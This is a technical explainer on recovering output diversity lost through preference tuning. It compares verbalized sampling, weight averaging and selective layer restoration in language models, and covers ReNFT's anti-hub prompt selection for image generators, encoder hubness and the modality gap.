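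The main drawbacks of verbalized sampling are extra computation and delay. An application that needs one story has to generate five and discard four. Zhang and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of answers, so their results don't account for the discarded ones. Asking for answers with stated probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.10, increases variety further. Users can adjust the threshold without access to the weights or sampling settings, which makes the method one of the few remedies available for closed models.

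### Averaging the base and tuned weights

Developers who have the weights of both models can change the distribution itself. The simplest way is to average every weight in the two networks:

W = αW(base) + (1 − α)W(tuned).

The average equals the tuned model at α = 0 and the base model at α = 1. If tuning changed only an adapter, averaging is the same as multiplying the adapter's contribution by 1 − α, so a developer can try many values of α without building new copies of the model. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than the original.

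But averaging weakens every change that tuning made, including those that make the model follow instructions. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) proposes a more selective method.

### Selective layer restoration

Earlier research had suggested that layers at different depths of a language model have different functions, so Zhang, Wang and Soh suspected that some layers contribute much more to collapse than others. Selective layer restoration resets one continuous block of layers to the base model's weights and leaves the other layers as tuned.

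The difficult part is choosing the block, because a 32-layer model has about 500 possible blocks and judging stories from each hybrid would be slow. Zhang, Wang and Soh instead wrote 20 prompts with digits and 20 with letters, such as requests for a random integer from 0 to 5 or a random letter from A to G. The valid answers to each prompt are known and only one token long, so the model's first-token probabilities give the exact distribution of answers without sampling.

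For a prompt with valid answers V, the validity score is the total probability that the model gives to them:

Q = Σ p(v), summed over v in V.

Diversity is the entropy among the valid answers after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1:

D = −Σ [p(v)/Q] log[p(v)/Q].

Suppose the tuned model, when asked for a digit from 0 to 5, answers 3 in 90 per cent of cases and each other digit in 2 per cent. Validity is 1.00 and diversity is 0.49, or 1.6 effective digits. A hybrid might answer 3 in 40 per cent of cases and each other valid digit in 11 per cent, with invalid answers making up the remaining 5 per cent. Validity would fall to 0.95, but diversity would rise to 1.61, or 5.0 effective digits.

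The selection rule averages both scores over the 40 prompts, rejects every block with validity below 90 per cent of the tuned model's, and picks the remaining block with the highest diversity. The whole search took 30 minutes to an hour on a single A100 graphics processor. It chose layers 12–17 for Llama-3.1-8B, 12–27 for Qwen2.5-7B and 17–27 for Gemma-2-9B, counting from 0.

Zhang, Wang and Soh then tested the hybrids on 300 creative prompts for poems, stories and jokes, with 32 samples per prompt. Restoring layers raised diversity by an average of 42.5 per cent and lowered quality, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 2.1 per cent. They reported that weight averaging, with α chosen by the same random-character test, raised diversity by 27.3 per cent and lowered quality by 6.0 per cent.

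The paper's individual scores give slightly worse figures for averaging, about 24 and 7 per cent. More than half of that gain comes from Qwen's jokes, where diversity more than doubled from a very low level. Without the jokes, averaging raised diversity by about 11 per cent and layer restoration by 35 per cent. The paper also lists the same diversity scores for Qwen's poems as for its stories, which is probably a copying error, but none of these problems changes which method did better.

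The reported values of α (0.85 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma) may also be misleading. The formula treats α as the base model's share, which would make Llama and Gemma mostly base model. But Qwen lost by far the most quality, so the values may be the tuned model's share instead. It would be safer to test both readings before reusing the values.

### How the remedies compare and combine

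Zhang, Wang and Soh also used 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, and sampled 128 answers to each. These tests directly compare most of the remedies. The table lists the average share of known correct answers that appeared at least once. The last column gives the share of sampled answers that were correct, as a range across the three models. All runs used min-p with a fraction of 0.1, at temperature 1 unless stated.

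| Remedy | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 98.6–99.9% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 32.9% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 98.2–99.0% |
| Weight averaging | 28.5% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 97.7–99.3% |
| Verbalized sampling (four answers per call) | 36.5% | 24.8% | 19.2% | 92.6–97.8% |
| Layer restoration | 46.1% | 22.6% | 30.7% | 96.8–97.8% |
| Layer restoration and verbalized sampling | 64.3% | 31.7% | 36.3% | 91.9–96.5% |
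| Layer restoration and temperature 1.5 | 61.7% | 40.8% | 50.6% | 94.7–97.8% |

Layer restoration combined well with both verbalized sampling and a higher temperature. Zhang, Wang and Soh emphasise that it complements verbalized sampling, but compared with that combination, raising the restored model's temperature yielded more answers for Qwen and Gemma and nearly as many for Llama. It was also slightly more accurate for Llama and clearly more accurate for Gemma, and it needed no special prompt. Raising the temperature did little for the collapsed Qwen and Gemma models, but it helped much more once restoration had made alternative answers more probable. These questions have very short answers, so a temperature of 1.5 may do more harm in long texts.

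Zhang, Wang and Soh tested whether the choice of block mattered by restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of each network. Restoring early layers had almost no effect. Llama's outputs covered 20.1 per cent of the answers, compared with 20.4 per cent before. Restoring late layers increased variety but caused more errors. Llama's coverage rose to 27.4 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 98.6 to 90.1 per cent. In Llama and Gemma, restoring middle layers gave the best balance of variety and accuracy.

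The Qwen control is harder to interpret because the paper reports different accuracies, 97.8 and 69.5 per cent, for two blocks that should be identical. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the selected block, 12–27, reaches the end of the network and should be the same as the late block. The paper must therefore describe at least one of them incorrectly.

The hybrids also solved more school mathematics problems than the tuned models. With 64 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose from 66 to 95 per cent for Llama and from 26 to 84 per cent for Gemma. This test favours the hybrids, because Zhang, Wang and Soh used only problems that the tuned model had failed when always choosing its most probable token. Almost any change to the model could help on such problems, so a fair test would also include problems that the tuned model had solved.

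The three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet whether the random-character test picks good blocks in much larger models. The paper also reports no safety tests, although returning layers to their base weights could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues did test the safety of verbalized sampling and found no loss.

### Whether lost modes are suppressed or erased

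Layer restoration copies weights from the base model, so a recovered mode may have been stored in the copied block. This makes the method weaker evidence for suppression than its results suggest. The results do show that undoing tuning in part of the network brings back many modes, and that the remaining tuned layers can still work with them. Showing that the tuned weights themselves can still generate a mode requires experiments that leave those weights unchanged.

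Verbalized sampling can restore some of the lost diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, at each stage of its training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. When poems were requested one at a time, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO, which is 24 per cent of the base level. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30 per cent, or 67 per cent of the base level. DPO therefore roughly halved the diversity of poems requested one at a time, but the model could still write varied poems.

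Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two tokens of this part of the text to tokens already judged valid, then let generation continue normally. Average diversity in meaning reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard cutoff and 0.25 with no filter, although results varied widely. This is further evidence that the models' probabilities included good alternatives that ordinary sampling could not separate from bad ones.

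Neither experiment shows that the recovered outputs are the same ones that tuning had made rare. A diversity score can also rise because the model produces new ideas. The test with US states is more specific, since it compared the frequencies of named answers. But the names of the states are needed for many other tasks, so they are among the things tuning is least likely to erase. Tuning may be more likely to erase minority opinions and unusual styles.

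By the end of Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training runs, Llama-3.1 almost never switched to the opposing cultural value on multiple-choice questions, even when explicitly instructed to. Verbalized sampling would probably help little at that point, because it also depends on the model responding correctly to a request for alternatives.

Much of the ability to switch sides seems to have been recoverable. After a small number of updates on recognition questions alone, success at switching rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on questions outside the training set. This fast recovery suggests that the model had kept some knowledge of the views but lost access to it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new training included correct answers for both sides and its prompts closely resembled the test prompts. But some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing answer could still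 write an argument for it, so failure in one format does not prove that a view is gone.

The Tulu result shows that a different prompt can recover much of the lost variety at inference time, which counts against the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues drew from removing Olmo 3's written reasoning. They themselves suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty could rediscover modes that earlier stages suppressed, which assumes those modes still exist.

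However, their conclusion may hold for some models. The Olmo models have a tenth as many parameters as the Tulu model, and smaller models benefit less from verbalized sampling. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues also show that one-sided training can eventually make even an explicit request ineffective. Testing verbalized sampling on the Olmo checkpoints would show whether a prompt can still restore their variety.

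The practical test is to ask the model explicitly for the missing alternatives, in more than one format. If they appear and are good, a better prompt may be enough. Otherwise, restoring layers is worth trying before further training, provided the base model could produce those alternatives.

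## Choosing repair prompts by their distance from the model's default output

When neither a better prompt nor restored layers bring back enough variety, the remaining option is to train the model further, and developers must choose which prompts to train it on. Choosing at random may fail because, on some prompts, a collapsed model's default output looks the same as a good answer.

Suppose tuning has pushed an image generator towards warmly lit portraits of women. For the prompt "portrait of a woman at sunset", such a picture is correct, so the reward model scores it highly and training on it strengthens the tendency. For "flat poster of a green bicycle", the same tendency adds an unrequested face or golden glow. A picture without those additions should score higher, so training on this prompt can counter the tendency.

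ReNFT, the repair method of Bao and colleagues, depends on this difference. For each prompt, it generates two pictures from the same initial noise. One takes a third of its denoising steps from the frozen base model, and the other takes a third from the tuned model's predictions for an empty prompt. ReNFT then chooses which picture to train towards, based mostly on the original reward model's scores. If the prompt already asks for what the reward model scores highly, the second picture may be chosen even though it carries the bias. Bao and colleagues believe that random selection finds many such prompts, because the PickScore training prompts lean towards what the reward model scores highly.

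### Scoring prompts against the hub

ReNFT detects the tuned model's default output from its unconditional samples. Tuning never rewarded the adapter for these samples, so any change in them is a side effect, and the adapter adds their recurring features whatever the prompt. A collapsed model's unconditional samples fall into a narrow cluster called the hub. Anti-hub prompts are those whose embeddings have low average similarity to these samples.

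The selection has five steps:

1. Generate 24 images from an empty prompt with the current model.
2. Embed them with the image encoder of SigLIP2, a pair of networks that place pictures and text in a shared space, so that a caption lies close to the pictures it describes.
3. Embed 1,000 candidate prompts with the matching text encoder.
4. Average each prompt's similarity to the 24 images.
5. Keep the prompts with the lowest averages.

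For a prompt c and M unconditional images u₁ to u_M, the score is

s(c) = (1/M) Σ ⟨e_text(c), e_img(uⱼ)⟩, summed over j from 1 to M,

where e_text and e_img are the two encoders and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which equals cosine similarity if the embeddings have length 1.

Here is an invented example with three prompts and two unconditional images, both of them warm-toned portraits:

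| Prompt | Similarity to image 1 | Similarity to image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil portrait of a queen | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Sailing ship in a storm | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Flat poster of a green bicycle | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

If there is room for two prompts, the method keeps the bicycle and the ship. Only the order of the similarities matters, so adding 0.1 to each of them would not change the choice.

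The average of the dot products equals the prompt embedding's dot product with the average image embedding, so the score measures the prompt's similarity to the centre of the unconditional samples. That centre summarises the samples well when they form one tight cluster.

ReNFT draws new unconditional images at every training step, so the ranking follows the hub as repair changes it. This adds 1,200 images over a 50-step repair. The text embeddings need to be computed only once. SigLIP2 is not used in the reward or the training loss, so training does not push the generator towards images that differ only in their SigLIP2 embeddings.

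### What the unconditional samples showed

Bao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with public weights, separately on PickScore and on GenEval. The base model's unconditional samples showed unrelated subjects, scenes, styles and palettes. After tuning on PickScore, the nine displayed samples were mostly warm-toned, highly detailed portraits of women with similar framing and backgrounds. After tuning on GenEval, they were mostly single full-body figures against plain backgrounds.

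Both adapters started from the same base model, so the difference between the hubs must come from the rewards and the prompts used with them. A plausible explanation for the GenEval hub is that a plain background makes objects easier for GenEval's detector to find and count.

The same biases appeared when the models received ordinary prompts. The PickScore-tuned model favoured one colour tone, crowded detail and single female subjects, and the GenEval-tuned model put objects on pure white backgrounds when the prompt specified how many to show. This agreement is the main reason to trust unconditional samples as a guide to the bias. Two versions of another generator, FLUX.2 klein, also converged on recurring portrait scenes after tuning on PickScore. The evidence is visual, though, as Bao and colleagues show grids of unconditional samples but report no diversity score for them.

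An older way to find a generator's default output is to give it prompts it is unlikely to have learned. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) first tried email addresses and words with several meanings, but these produced too few default images. It then looked for plausible prompts that were rare or absent in a searchable index of 5.8 billion captioned images. This approach needs only the ordinary prompt box, so it might suit closed generators that do not accept an empty prompt. However, the study did not use it to detect the effects of preference tuning.

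### The same noise before and after repair

Readers can also compare the grids picture by picture, because Bao and colleagues used the same initial noises for the base model, the collapsed checkpoint, and the checkpoints after 20 and 40 steps of repair. With the same noise and no prompt, any difference between two pictures in the same position is due to the weights.

At step 20, the people and settings had become more varied. By step 40, the subjects, compositions and palettes had too, although the grid was still less varied than the base model's. Each picture also kept some features of the base model's picture from the same noise. For example, a blue background tended to stay blue in the collapsed model and during repair. This resemblance grew stronger as variety returned.

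Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the missing modes are suppressed rather than deleted. The collapsed checkpoint is better evidence for this than the repaired ones. If its pictures still vary with the noise in some of the ways the base model's did, tuning has compressed the old relation between noise and picture without replacing it. The repaired checkpoints could have relearned some of the old behaviour, because ReNFT trains them on pictures made partly with the base model.

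Judging nine pictures by eye cannot establish whether the collapsed model has kept part of the base model's mapping from noise to pictures. A numerical test would compare each collapsed or repaired picture with the base picture from the same noise, then with base pictures from other noises. If the collapsed model's pictures are clearly more similar to the base pictures from the same noise, it has kept part of that mapping.

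### The control with random prompts

To test whether the choice of prompts mattered, Bao and colleagues repeated the PickScore repair with random prompts from the same candidate pool. Both runs started from the same collapsed checkpoint and had the same number of prompts, sampling budget, update rule and 50-step limit. Reward changed in almost the same way in both. Diversity rose briefly with random prompts and then fell below its starting level, but with anti-hub prompts it kept most of its recovery.

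The runs had similar rewards, so it is hard to attribute the difference to one run giving up more reward for variety. Broad coverage of the prompt bank does not explain it either, since random prompts would normally cover the bank more evenly than prompts from one end of a ranking. The update rule required at least half of the pictures that the model trained towards to come from the route with base-model steps, but this was evidently not enough when the prompts were random.

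The control shows that the choice of prompts mattered in this setup, which had one generator, one reward model and one collapsed checkpoint. Bao and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Seeds can make a large difference in this kind of work. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026), in *SPROUT*, tested a different method of prompt selection with three seeds. The method reached random selection's best score 1.17 times as fast with one seed and 2.55 times as fast with another.

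The control does not show that low similarity to the hub is the best criterion, because random choice was the only alternative. Bao and colleagues varied the size of the candidate pool but not the rule for choosing from it. Anti-hub prompts may also differ from random ones in length, difficulty or how often they ask for people, and any of these could have helped. Leaving out portrait prompts might have worked just as well. Bao and colleagues also did not report whether the reward gap between ReNFT's two pictures was larger on anti-hub prompts, though their explanation implies that it was.

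That gap could be used to select prompts. Generating one pair for each of 1,000 candidates would take 2,000 images. The reward model could best detect the bias on the prompts where the image made with base-model steps outscored the other by the widest margin.

### Choosing the prompts with the least varied outputs

A more direct approach is to sample each candidate prompt several times and keep the prompts whose outputs differ least. However, at 12 images per prompt, 1,000 candidates require 12,000 images, while one round of anti-hub scoring requires 24.

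The rule would also select prompts that should have similar outputs. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) found that images become much less varied as prompts become longer and more detailed, even when the images still match the prompt. A prompt that specifies the subject, pose, lighting and background leaves little to vary, so the rule would favour it even in a model without mode collapse.

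Language models have the same problem with factual questions. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions from the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 2 questions for the base model and on 57 for the tuned model. Choosing the least diverse prompts for repair would put those 57 first, although on some of them the tuned model may be giving the correct answer every time.

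Measuring how much diversity has fallen since the base model would be better than measuring its current level. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) ranked 100 prompts by how similar a model's answers were after each stage of tuning. The rankings barely changed from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and then to reinforcement learning, with rank correlations between 0.870 and 0.994 across four models. So the prompts with the least varied answers at the end were mostly those with the least varied answers before preference tuning began. The comparison should cover only acceptable outputs where they can be identified.

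The prompts that lost the most variety may not be where the problem began. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models were trained on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning, their answers became less varied on questions they had solved, and then on unsolved questions too. If recovery spreads between prompts in the same way, repair would not need to include every affected prompt. Anti-hub selection relies on this, since it trains on prompts far from the hub to correct a habit that also affects the others.

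### Clustering for coverage

Another option is to group the candidate prompts by meaning and take some from each group. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) did this in *T-DIG* to prepare training data for a language model that writes varied prompts for a frozen image generator. They started with 103,672 distinct prompts and had another language model remove unsuitable ones, including any for which it could not name at least three meaningful ways the picture could vary. About 80 per cent remained. To reduce the many near-duplicates among these, they clustered the prompts and sampled from each cluster, leaving about 20,000.

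The filter for three kinds of variation would also help with repair, because it removes prompts that allow only one kind of picture. Clustering requires no images and could correct a skewed prompt bank. Suppose 600 of 1,000 prompts ask for portraits but fill only 4 of 20 clusters. Random selection gives 60 per cent portraits, while sampling equally from the clusters gives 20 per cent. Equal sampling alone would therefore remove many of the prompts for which the biased output looks like the right answer. This would make clustered prompts a harder baseline for anti-hub selection than random prompts were, but Bao and colleagues did not include a repair run with them.

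Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that coverage also matters when prompts already have a score. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 rounds of eight prompts each and predicted from a prompt's text how large an update it would cause. When they always took the eight prompts with the highest predictions, each run used only 279 to 461 different prompts, and one prompt appeared up to 78 times. When they accepted prompts at random, with better odds for those with higher predictions, each run used about 790. Random acceptance also improved the average GenEval score over training by more, although with three seeds the difference between the two rules was not statistically clear. When they predicted reward variance instead, always taking the top eight made one run fail almost completely, with a GenEval score below 0.001. They did not measure the variety of the images in any of these runs.

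ReNFT also takes prompts from one end of a ranking, so it would be sensible to test a random rule that favours low similarity. One could also score the batch as a whole. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) adds a bonus for batch diversity to the individual prompts' scores, then builds the batch by repeatedly choosing the prompt that raises the total most. Replacing its difficulty score with distance from the hub would select prompts far from the hub and from each other.

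### Uncertainty and reward variance

Selecting prompts by reward-model uncertainty is meant to find those with unreliable scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates uncertainty with several small scoring networks that take the same features from a frozen language model as input. The average of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. If three networks gave the same output for a prompt scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, more human ratings on that prompt would probably be useful.

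Choosing prompts on which the scorers disagree could improve a reward model before a new tuning run, but it is poorly suited to finding collapse. The scorers share their input features and training data, so they may all have learned to overrate glossy portraits. They would then agree on the prompts most affected by that bias, and the method would miss those prompts.

The generator's uncertainty is even less suitable for choosing repair prompts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for online DPO that first selects the prompts with the highest-entropy answers, then the answer pairs with the largest reward gap. Collapsed prompts have low entropy, so this rule would avoid the prompts most in need of repair. Even in ordinary tuning, the method had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

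Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. Oh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, to be harmless. Under two of the judges, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points, with large differences between runs, while active selection barely changed it. These figures measure accuracy rather than variety, but they show that the value of selecting prompts can depend on how unstable the training is. Training from the collapsed checkpoint in ReNFT may be similarly unstable.

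Recent work on image generators mostly favours prompts whose images receive widely different rewards, because GRPO and similar methods learn from reward differences within a group. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on three filtered sets of prompts. Filtering by reward variance gave a GenEval score of 0.83, while the other two filters gave 0.80 and 0.82. The paper did not compare these filters with a random subset. Hu and colleagues tested its full method and did not find it clearly better than random selection.

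Ordinary tuning is faster on prompts with high reward variance, but selecting for high variance would leave out fully collapsed prompts, because their images are nearly identical and get nearly identical rewards. ReNFT can still learn from these prompts because its two images come from different routes and can differ even when ordinary samples do not.

### Counterparts in language models

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) ran the closest language-model counterpart of the empty-prompt probe. They gave 16 models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark, and collected 256,000 continuations. They left out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, because models given the template often just asked what the user wanted.

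The most common subjects differed between model families. Programming and mathematics made up 52 per cent of the text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, while Llama's most common category was literature, at 9 per cent. These percentages do not measure how good a family is at a subject. The outputs covered a broader range than the hubs in ReNFT, and it took 123 categories to account for 98.6 per cent of the text across all the models. An average embedding of such varied samples might not resemble any of them, so a language-model version of anti-hub scoring may need to measure the distance to several clusters. About 7 per cent of the outputs broke down into repeated phrases, which would have to be removed before scoring.

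Kwon and Zou compared families of models, not base models with their tuned versions, so their results do not isolate the effect of tuning. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) made that comparison with eight prompts that named a domain but left the topic open. Across 50 completions of each prompt, the tuned model's output covered a much narrower range of topics than the base model's in every domain. Open-ended prompts can therefore reveal a tuned language model's defaults, but neither study used those defaults to select prompts for repair, and there seems to be no published test of whether doing so would restore variety.

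## When low-similarity prompts are rare or uninformative

Anti-hub selection takes prompts from one end of a ranking, and prompts can land there for reasons unrelated to collapse. A string of stray characters has little in common with a warmly lit portrait, but it has little in common with any other picture either. The main ways the selection can fail are:

| Problem | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
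| Malformed or meaningless prompts | The selection includes fragments, leftover code or empty phrases | Read the selected prompts from several training steps |
| Requests too rare to matter | Variety recovers on the selected prompts but hardly at all on ordinary ones | Measure diversity on a random sample of real requests |
| Unreliable rewards | Pictures that win on reward look worse to people | Have people judge pairs from selected and random prompts |
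| Tied rewards | Many pairs of candidate pictures get equal scores | Count ties, separating pairs that both pass from pairs that both fail |
| Encoder effects | The base model's samples give nearly the same ranking | Score the prompts against the base model's unconditional samples, and with another encoder |
| A default output with several clusters | Some selected prompts ask for one of the model's defaults | Cluster the unconditional samples |

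### Broken prompts and the size of the pool

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate prompts are broken and that all 30 are among the 48 with the lowest similarity. If a repair trains on those 48 prompts, 62.5 per cent of its training prompts are broken. A random selection of 48 would include one or two broken prompts on average.

Neither of ReNFT's two candidate pictures can be right for a meaningless prompt, but the reward model still scores both. PickScore's continuous scores seldom tie, so one picture usually scores higher because of its general look. Training on that result could strengthen the bias that the repair is meant to remove.

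A larger pool should make this worse. If 3 per cent of prompts are always broken and always rank lowest, a pool of 500 puts 15 broken prompts among the lowest 48. A pool of 2,000 contains 60 broken prompts, enough to fill all 48 places.

Bao and colleagues found that pools of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 prompts gave nearly identical reward and diversity in the PickScore repair, while a pool of 500 kept the most reward but recovered noticeably less diversity. Their settings list 48 distinct samples per epoch. If they also selected 48 prompts, these were the lowest 9.6 per cent of the smallest pool and the lowest 1.6 per cent of the largest, and using the more extreme tail did no visible harm.

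This is good evidence that the PickScore prompts are not like those in the illustration, where the repair with 3,000 candidates would have trained only on broken prompts. Either few broken prompts are in the tail of that dataset, or a 50-step repair can work despite them. Bao and colleagues did not report how many of the selected prompts were broken, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The test also used only one generator and one reward model, and results might differ on an uncleaned log of user requests.

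Bao and colleagues attribute the weaker result with 500 candidates to insufficient coverage of the prompt bank. But the 48 lowest-similarity prompts out of 500 are also closer to the hub, on average, than the 48 lowest out of 1,000, so the bias may have been harder to expose.

### Rare requests, unreliable rewards and ties

A valid prompt can still be a poor choice if users rarely ask for anything like it. Suppose such prompts make up 5 per cent of a service's traffic and start with average diversity. If repair doubles their diversity and changes nothing else, diversity across all requests rises by only 5 per cent.

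The rarity of low-similarity prompts matters less if the recovery in diversity spreads to common prompts. It seems to have spread in ReNFT, because diversity also rose on 100 held-out prompts. A developer can check this elsewhere by reporting diversity separately for ordinary prompts near the hub and far from it.

The reward model may be least accurate on unusual prompts, since it probably learned from few comparisons like them. Bao and colleagues did not test this directly, but one of their examples shows how a reward model's preference can remain after repair. The prompt asked for a pineapple character in film director Wes Anderson's pastel style. The base version of FLUX.2 klein drew pineapple characters, while the tuned and repaired versions both converged on pineapple heads with human bodies. Bao and colleagues suspect that PickScore gives higher scores to human-like subjects. The repair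 made the backgrounds cleaner and more varied, but it ranked pictures with the same reward model, so the ranking gave no signal to remove a feature that both candidates shared.

Human judgements can show whether the reward is less reliable in the tail. If people agree with the reward model on 70 of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The same test on random prompts is needed for comparison, because even a good reward model disagrees with people fairly often.

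Ties are mainly a problem with rule-based rewards. GenEval's scores take only a few values, and Bao and colleagues report frequent ties between the two candidate pictures. They break these ties almost evenly, with a slight preference for the picture made with base-model steps. The weights still change after a tie, but the reward gives no information about which direction is better.

A tie between two correct pictures may be useful, because training towards either one at random avoids favouring a single style. A tie between two failures is worse, because the model trains towards an incorrect picture. ReNFT recovered diversity on GenEval despite the ties, so a high tie rate alone is not a reason to reject a prompt, but a prompt for which both pictures repeatedly fail should probably be removed.

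### Hubs and antihubs in high-dimensional spaces

Some of a prompt's score comes from the encoder, whatever the generator produces. One reason is hubness, a property of nearest neighbours in spaces with many dimensions. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, defined it with a simple count:

N_k(x) = the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours.

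The average of N_k over a dataset is always k. In high-dimensional data, however, a few points, called hubs, appear in very many nearest-neighbor lists, while others, called antihubs, appear in few or none.

Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how many other points had each one among their five nearest neighbours. The skewness of these counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. In 100 dimensions, some points had counts of several hundred.

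This happens because nearly all the points in a high-dimensional cloud are about equally far from its centre and from each other. A point slightly closer to the centre is also slightly closer to most other points. Since the distances differ so little, that is enough to put it on many nearest-neighbour lists. In 50 real datasets, hubs tended to lie near the centres of clusters. Antihubs lay far from all other points, so Radovanović and colleagues treat them as a kind of outlier.

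ReNFT's anti-hub prompts are scored by their distance from one cluster of generated pictures, not by how often they are neighbours of other prompts. A request for a bicycle poster can therefore be far from the portrait hub and still have hundreds of similar prompts around it, while a garbled request for a portrait can be close to the hub and have no near neighbours. Prompts that are far from everything fall into both groups, and broken prompts are likely to be among them.

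Hubs need not share any meaning with their neighbours. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "nuisance hubs" for those that arise only because distances are nearly equal, and notes that a little noise can then change which point is nearest. Prompt rankings may be unstable for the same reason. Generating another 24 unconditional images and repeating the selection would test this. Two unrelated selections of 48 from 1,000 prompts would share only about two prompts, so selections from a stable ranking should share far more.

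Encoders that compare text with images have hubs too. *TowerBridge* (2026) tested 21 versions of CLIP, a widely used encoder pair, on finding the picture that matches a caption. In the median version, 28.1 per cent of the wrong answers were hub pictures. A hub picture among the unconditional samples raises the scores of many prompts together and changes their order little. A prompt that scores low with nearly every picture is a bigger problem, because it will be selected whatever the generator's default output is.

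### The gap between text and image embeddings

CLIP and similar encoders put text and images in different parts of their shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. For CLIP, whose embeddings all have length 1, they measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image and the average caption. They also found that even an untrained network produces embeddings that lie in a narrow cone, and that different random starting weights produce different cones, so the image and text embeddings start apart. Training keeps them apart because it mainly requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions.

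A similarity score means little by itself. On a standard set of captioned photographs, *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) reports an average similarity of 0.26 between a picture and its own caption, but 0.35 between two unrelated captions. A fixed threshold such as "below 0.1" cannot carry over from one encoder to another.

The gap is larger in ReNFT's encoder, SigLIP2. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured a distance of 1.05 between the averages on the same kind of photographs, compared with 0.82 for CLIP. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists explanations including the starting weights, the training loss, mismatched pairs and insufficient training. For the type of loss used in SigLIP, *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive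 Loss* (2025) proves that a gap must appear if all matching pairs have positive similarity and all others negative. A plane then separates the images from almost all the captions, so the gap can exist even in an encoder that matches every pair correctly.

A gap that lowered every prompt's score by the same amount would not affect selection, but its effect varies between prompts. Let t be a prompt's embedding and m the average embedding of pictures in general. The average embedding of the unconditional samples can be written as m + h, where h is whatever distinguishes the model's default output from other pictures. The anti-hub score is then

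s = ⟨t, m⟩ + ⟨t, h⟩.

The first term does not depend on tuning. If it varies more between prompts than the second term does, the ranking mostly reflects the encoder.

Moving the two averages together is risky. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues tested this in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), using CLIP to classify pictures from ten datasets by choosing the class name most similar to each picture. A small shift often improved accuracy, but a large one reduced it and concentrated the predictions on a few classes. The shift changes each class's score by an amount that depends on the class name's position relative to the gap. When the shift was large enough to close the gap, this amount had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of pictures assigned to the class.

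An alternative is to score each prompt against the base model's unconditional samples as well, and subtract that score from the tuned model's. The term ⟨t, m⟩ then cancels, leaving the change that tuning caused. This costs only 24 more images, since the base model stays the same throughout repair. With invented numbers:

| Prompt | Similarity to tuned model's samples | Similarity to base model's samples | Difference |
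|---|---|---|---|
| Oil portrait of a queen | 0.13 | 0.06 | +0.07 |
| Sailing ship in a storm | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Flat poster of a green bicycle | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| A string of stray characters | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

If only two prompts can be selected, the ordinary score selects the stray characters and the bicycle, while the difference selects the bicycle and the ship. Bao and colleagues did not try selecting by the difference. It could introduce its own biases, so it would need the same comparison with random selection as the original score.

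A second encoder is another useful check. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested several encoders on matching pictures with captions in batches of 256. On ordinary photographs, SigLIP2 and its predecessor SigLIP both ranked the right match first 81 per cent of the time. On pairs collected from the web, SigLIP did so 96 per cent of the time and SigLIP2 only 36 per cent. Such a large drop on one dataset may come from how the experiment prepared the text, but a developer could make the same mistake when scoring prompts.

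### When the default output has several clusters

The anti-hub score compares each prompt with the average of the unconditional samples, which can be misleading if those samples form more than one cluster. Suppose half are portraits and half are neon cityscapes. A wedding portrait prompt might have a similarity of 0.16 to the portraits and −0.06 to the cityscapes, for an average of 0.05. A bicycle poster prompt with a similarity of 0.06 to both averages 0.06. The score therefore ranks the wedding portrait as further from the default output, even though half of the default output is portraits.

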